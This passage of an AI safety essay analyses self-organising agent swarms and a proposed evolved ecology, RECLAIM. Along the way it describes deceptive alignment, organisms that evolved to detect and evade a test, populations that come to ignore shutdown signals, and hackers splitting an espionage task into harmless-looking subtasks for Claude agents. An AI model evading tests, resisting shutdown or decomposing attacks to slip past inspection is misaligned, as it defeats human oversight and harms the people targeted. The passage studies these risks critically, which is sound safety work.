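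A system without a leader isn't necessarily hard to stop. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept running on OpenAI's own computers, so somebody could have cut the power. Copies on other people's machines are harder to stop. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) recalls a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. The program was far too simple to want to survive, but it was hard to stop because no single owner controlled the machines it reached.

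Responsibility is also less clear. If a company tells an agent to cut costs and the agent breaks the law to do so, an investigator can start with the instruction. A company that runs a self-organising system might truthfully say that it never asked for the harmful result. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, note that laws deal with individuals or organisations, which leaves the treatment of swarms uncertain. Franklin interviews the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the idea that a group such as a corporation can be a goal-directed agent. That idea might fit agents that share a purpose, but would be hard to apply to a group without one. *When "Agentic" Goes Rogue* (2026) argues that useful multi-agent systems succeed because explicit roles, norms and protocols structure their agents' autonomy. Written roles would also give an investigator a starting point, but people would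 have to assign them, so the system would organise less by itself.

### The case that safety would improve

Zare argues that RECLAIM would remove the causes of both reward hacking and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. People often rate agreeable, confident answers above uncertain ones, so training on their ratings makes models more agreeable. This would not happen in RECLAIM because nobody would rate its units.

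Zare also expects less deceptive alignment, in which a model whose internal goal differs from its training objective behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. RECLAIM's units have no explicit training objective for an internal goal to differ from.

The argument about sycophancy is sound as long as nobody selects units for pleasing people. The argument about deception is weaker, because researchers who cared about safety would test the evolved ecologies and discard any that looked dangerous, which would favour units that only looked safe.

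Digital organisms have evolved to evade a test without needing a goal or any understanding of the test. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria's program tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Because the test deleted mutants that copied faster there, the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves in it, while continuing to copy quickly everywhere else.

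Zare's broader aim is "ecological alignment", which means creating conditions in which harmful behaviour uses more energy than it brings in. But the energy equation has no term for harm to people. Suppose a unit gains 0.5 energy per step and finds a way to gain another 0.2 by disrupting a network that people use. Its lineage will then grow faster. To cancel the advantage, the researcher would have to deduct more than 0.2 for each harmful step. If a detector caught only one harmful step in ten, each deduction would have to be more than 2, and any unit that evaded the detector would lose nothing. The researcher would have written a measure of harm that units could exploit, which is the problem RECLAIM was supposed to remove.

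Zare acknowledges that control would be indirect, because researchers could set the data, energy costs and mutation rate but not the resulting behaviour. Zare thinks this is worth accepting if researchers design the environment carefully enough. Zare also acknowledges that complex units might become mesa-optimisers, with internal goals that differ from what keeps them alive. Zare treats this as an open question and says that RECLAIM doesn't guarantee the safety of whatever emerges.

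A mature ecology could contain hundreds of thousands of units, each with its own internal structure, and Zare accepts that nobody could interpret them connection by connection. Researchers could instead ask which pressures produced a population and trace the ancestry of any unit. Zare considers this causal history more transparent than that of an ordinary neural network. The advantage seems small, because developers of ordinary networks also know the loss, the data and the update rule, and can save copies throughout training, yet they still find it hard to predict what the finished network will do. Researchers could similarly know that units evolved to predict text without knowing what those units would do with access to a bank account.

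### The case that safety would get worse

Zare predicts that separate runs of RECLAIM will produce very different populations and counts this as a sign of success, but it is a serious drawback for safety testing. Zare uses Pólya's urn to model how identical units come to specialise. The urn starts with one red marble and one blue one, and someone repeatedly draws a marble at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red marbles eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

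Suppose an ecology is dangerous if one specialisation takes over more than 90% of its units, and that the specialisation's share settles the way the share of red marbles does. One run in ten will then be dangerous. Researchers who tested five runs would have a 59% chance of seeing only safe ones, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous run. They could avoid some of this uncertainty by copying a whole ecology that had passed its tests, but the copy would keep evolving, so the test results would gradually go out of date.

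Ordinary training runs also differ from one another, but developers can compare them on the same target, even if that target is imperfect, and can stop training before they release a model.

Selection for persistence could also make an imperfect off switch less reliable each time it is used, even if no unit has a goal of staying alive. Suppose 1,000 units are supposed to shut down on receiving a signal, but ten have an inherited fault that makes them ignore it. After the first signal, only those ten remain. If they copy themselves, seven doublings are enough to refill the population. Nearly all the new units will have the fault, so the next signal will stop almost none of them.

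This happens only if the signal works through the units' own behaviour. In RECLAIM as Zare describes it, a researcher could stop the computer running the simulation, and no unit could influence that. The risk would be greater for robots or programs that had to recognise and obey a command themselves.

Checking the parts of a system one at a time can also miss what the whole system is doing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude split the work into subtasks that looked harmless, and other Claude agents carried them out. An inspector could have approved every subtask without noticing the attack.

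Those hackers had a goal, so the problem can arise even with explicit goals. Giving the members good goals doesn't solve it. *Emerging misalignment in multi agent governance simulations* describes two simulations in which the agents' only objectives were to keep the system lawful and cooperative, yet they produced sabotage, information warfare and regulatory gridlock. The written objectives did make the failure easy to recognise, because sabotage is plainly uncooperative.

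### A swarm in front of a fire exit

In a hypothetical warehouse, 60 robots carry boxes from the shelves to two loading bays. Loaded robots leave digital trails on a shared map, and other robots tend to follow the strongest trail. Almost all the robots use the east bay because it is nearer, but it is beside a fire exit. A round trip takes 12 minutes without waiting, and the bay can unload four robots a minute, so 48 robots are enough to keep it busy. The other 12 wait in a queue, which stretches across the exit.

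No robot has a rule about the exit. The bay is never idle, so the swarm appears to be working well, and the operators recognise the problem only because they know the fire regulations.

If a central planner controlled the robots, the operators could give the planner a rule that no robot may stop within three metres of the exit, and it would work out new routes. It might satisfy the wording of the rule by making the robots creep back and forth in front of the door. The operators would then have to rewrite the rule, but they would have only that rule to change and one program to test.

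Without a planner, the operators could try guided self-organisation, which means steering a self-organising system towards a result without directing each of its parts. In computer games built around swarms, players do this in several ways, as described by von Mammen, in *Self-Organisation in Games, Games on Self-Organisation*. Each has a counterpart in the warehouse:

- Control one member. In a beehive game, the player flies one bee to a flower, and it recruits others when it returns. The operators could drive one robot to the west bay to start a new trail. If the robots chose as Argentine ants do, with 200 past trips on the east trail and 10 on the west, fewer than 2% would go west.
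- Change the population. In an aquarium game, the player can only add and remove fish, plants and other parts of the ecosystem. Removing 12 robots would end the queue without reducing deliveries. But a two-minute hold-up at the bay would create a queue of eight, which would take about ten minutes to start shrinking.
- Change the connections. In a game about an epidemic, the player puts up barricades and one-way locks. The operators could paint a line that robots won't cross. This would clear the exit, but the queue might move into the aisle that people need to reach it.
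- Change the trails or surroundings. In an ant game, the player sprays and washes away scent. Wiping the east trail would help for a while, but a new one would probably form because the east bay would still be nearer.
- Change the settings. In a flocking game, the player adjusts how strongly the members attract one another. Doubling the gap between waiting robots from one metre to two would leave room for people to pass, but would also double the length of the queue.

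It would be better to make waiting robots weaken the trail they are on. A long queue would then send more robots west, much as crowding at a food source limits an ant trail. This adds negative feedback but doesn't guarantee a clear exit, because a queue has to form before the feedback has any effect.

A guarantee would require each robot to follow a rule like the one for a box junction, which tells drivers not to enter until they can leave. If the protected area were three metres across and a robot could sense only two metres ahead, the robot couldn't tell whether there was room on the far side. The operators would then have to install better sensors or have the bay send a signal. A robot that broke down inside the area would still block it.

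Switching the swarm off could make an evacuation harder, because if the fire alarm made every robot stop, up to 12 of them would be stuck in front of the exit. The alarm would have to make them clear the area first. A local rule could do this, for example by making each robot back away as soon as there is space behind it. The last robot in the queue would move first, and if each of the others started two seconds after the one behind it, the front robot in a queue of 12 would start after 22 seconds. The operators could test this rule, but they would need a written standard to test it against, such as clearing the area within 60 seconds.

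Von Mammen says researchers haven't found a universal, optimal way to control self-organising systems. People may not know what they want at first or may change their minds, so trial and error is often the only option. Games let them practise without doing damage, as a simulated warehouse would. In one of von Mammen's games, the player can place tiles on the ground while an evolutionary program searches for settings that keep the swarm over them as long as possible. The warehouse's operators could use such a program to keep the queue away from the door, but the tiles would be an explicit goal.

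### Safety limits for a learner without a reward

A rule about a fire exit limits how robots do their work without specifying what the work is. People can write such limits even for an agent that learns without a reward function. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GCSL-NF, their method for learning from successes and failures how to reach goals.

In a simulated navigation task, researchers placed a circular danger zone between many of the starting points and goals. GCSL-NF trains a network to estimate the probability that an action will lead to the goal. Whenever an action would have taken the agent into the danger zone, they set the target for that estimate to zero, as though the action were certain to fail. They added no reward or penalty and didn't change how the simulation worked.

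Some versions also trained with a guard, which either replaced an unsafe action with the best safe one or made the agent stay where it was. The researchers then switched the guard off and recorded 5,000 test journeys for each method and setting. Almost all the versions of GCSL-NF reached their goals accurately and kept out of the centre of the zone, so the agents had learned to avoid it. The older method, GCSL, also got better at avoiding the centre when it trained with the guard that picked safe alternatives, but it reached its goals less accurately.

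A second experiment used a limit that depended on the agent's past. The agent had to travel between opposite corners of a square and pass through one of the other two corners on the way, depending on its direction of travel. A program checked each finished journey, removed shortcuts from the examples the agent imitated, and treated complete journeys that broke the rule as failures. GCSL-NF learned the rule more reliably than two methods that received a delayed penalty for breaking it.

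Zhang and colleagues say their results are not a formal guarantee, so it would be sensible to keep a guard running after deployment where possible. The agents had goals throughout, and people wrote the limits. These experiments show that people can impose safety limits without a reward function, but not that a learner without goals would be safe.

Both limits were also easy for a program to check, because a robot is either inside a circle or outside it. There is no such test for "don't manipulate anyone". Limits on a group can be difficult too, because a robot can avoid a circle by itself but can't obey a limit of three robots per corridor without knowing how many are already there.

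### Rules for a shared environment

One company owns the warehouse and can change every robot in it. Agents that trade or negotiate on the internet will belong to many owners, and some of those owners may not care about safety. Bariach and Law argue that people should therefore invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives that agents share as in the agents themselves.

They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a catch. If the ten go unpunished, more captains may ignore the next warning. Suppose ignoring a warning brings in an extra £2,000 and inspectors catch one in four of the boats that do so. A fine of more than £8,000 would make ignoring warnings unprofitable on average, even for captains who don't care about whales.

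Zare also wants to shape behaviour through the environment, but Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential. Their approach doesn't remove explicit goals either. A fine for harming whales is a written target for a whole population instead of a single agent. It could also fail in a familiar way, because captains might learn to avoid the inspectors instead of the whales.

Researchers have begun to suggest such rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify markets of AI agents by whether they arise by accident or design, and by how separate they are from the human economy. They think the world is heading for an accidental agent economy with few barriers between it and the human one. Their proposals include auctions to share resources fairly and "mission economies" to coordinate agents around collective goals.

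Agents could also develop their own rules through self-organisation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how norms might spread as agents imitate one another and use sanctions or reputation to punish those that deviate. If these norms controlled access to resources, they could create hierarchies or discrimination that outsiders couldn't see.

Somebody also needs the power to enforce the rules. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer several institutions with different powers, as in financial markets, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach someone with the authority to fix it. In the warehouse, that person could complain to the owner, but there might be nobody to complain to if the agents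 belonged to 50 companies and each had followed its instructions.

### Other designs without long-term goals

Self-organisation isn't the only alternative to an agent that pursues a goal. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) concluded that because intelligence doesn't require goals, researchers should look for other designs that are also economically useful. Shah was mainly concerned with agents that optimise for one goal over the long term. Most of the designs Shah and others discussed still take instructions or questions from people, so they have explicit goals, and none is a swarm.

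One alternative to an agent with long-term goals is a system that follows requests with common sense. It would let its user change a request, even if it could then no longer complete the original, because it would understand that people don't want to be stopped from doing so. Another alternative, comprehensive AI services, divides difficult work among many limited systems. One service might spend an hour on a plan, and another might spend an hour on the next step and leave instructions for the service after it. Each service might pursue a goal for its hour, but none would optimise for the long term. A thousand of these hours could still add up to six weeks' work on a single plan, so people would need to check the plan as well as the services.

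Steven Byrnes suggested two more designs in the comments on Shah's essay. The first is an oracle (a system that answers questions) that doesn't model the effects of its own answers. It would search its knowledge for a fixed number of steps and give its best guess. Byrnes argued that it could never manipulate its user, because manipulation requires predicting an answer's effects, but he said that how to build it was an open question. Such an oracle could still cause harm by accident. If someone asked it whether a bank was likely to fail and published the answer "yes", customers might rush to withdraw their money.

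Byrnes's second suggestion is to extract an AI's knowledge of the world and let people browse it like an encyclopaedia. They could look up what causes a disease or explore what might happen if they adopted a policy, and make their own decisions. This would require an AI whose knowledge people could read.

Another commenter, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proposed logic programs, which only try to prove or disprove statements. Shah agreed that these lack goals, but pointed out that someone could ask such a program which action would maximise a particular function and then take that action. The resulting behaviour would be goal-directed, even though the program hadn't changed.

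Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, asked whether Shah was really more optimistic about designs without goals. Dai was about equally pessimistic about both approaches and listed three advantages of agents with goals. Researchers already have a body of theory about such agents, which might one day allow them to reason rigorously about the agents' safety. Agents with goals are also economically efficient without extra work, whereas the alternatives have to be made both efficient and safe, and competition might push those alternatives back towards goals. Finally, agents with goals might avoid some weaknesses of human supervisors, who can be manipulated, fail to cooperate or gradually change their values.

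Shah mostly agreed that these were advantages but remained more optimistic about the alternatives. In Shah's view, there probably isn't enough time for a formal solution, and a good enough informal one would very likely work. A system that might cause a catastrophe is also less efficient than it looks, so the alternatives have a lower standard to meet if developers recognise the danger. Shah also replied that a goal has to come from people too, so it could carry the same human weaknesses.

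Dai answered that the goal could refer to idealised people, who would have better judgement than real supervisors. Shah suggested that real people could defer to idealised ones without building this into an agent's goal. Dai worried that someone might corrupt the real people before they could defer. Dai also said that theory helps researchers think clearly even when they can't produce a formal solution, and that it was confusing to compare agents that accept correction with agents that pursue goals. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of trying to build agents without goals.
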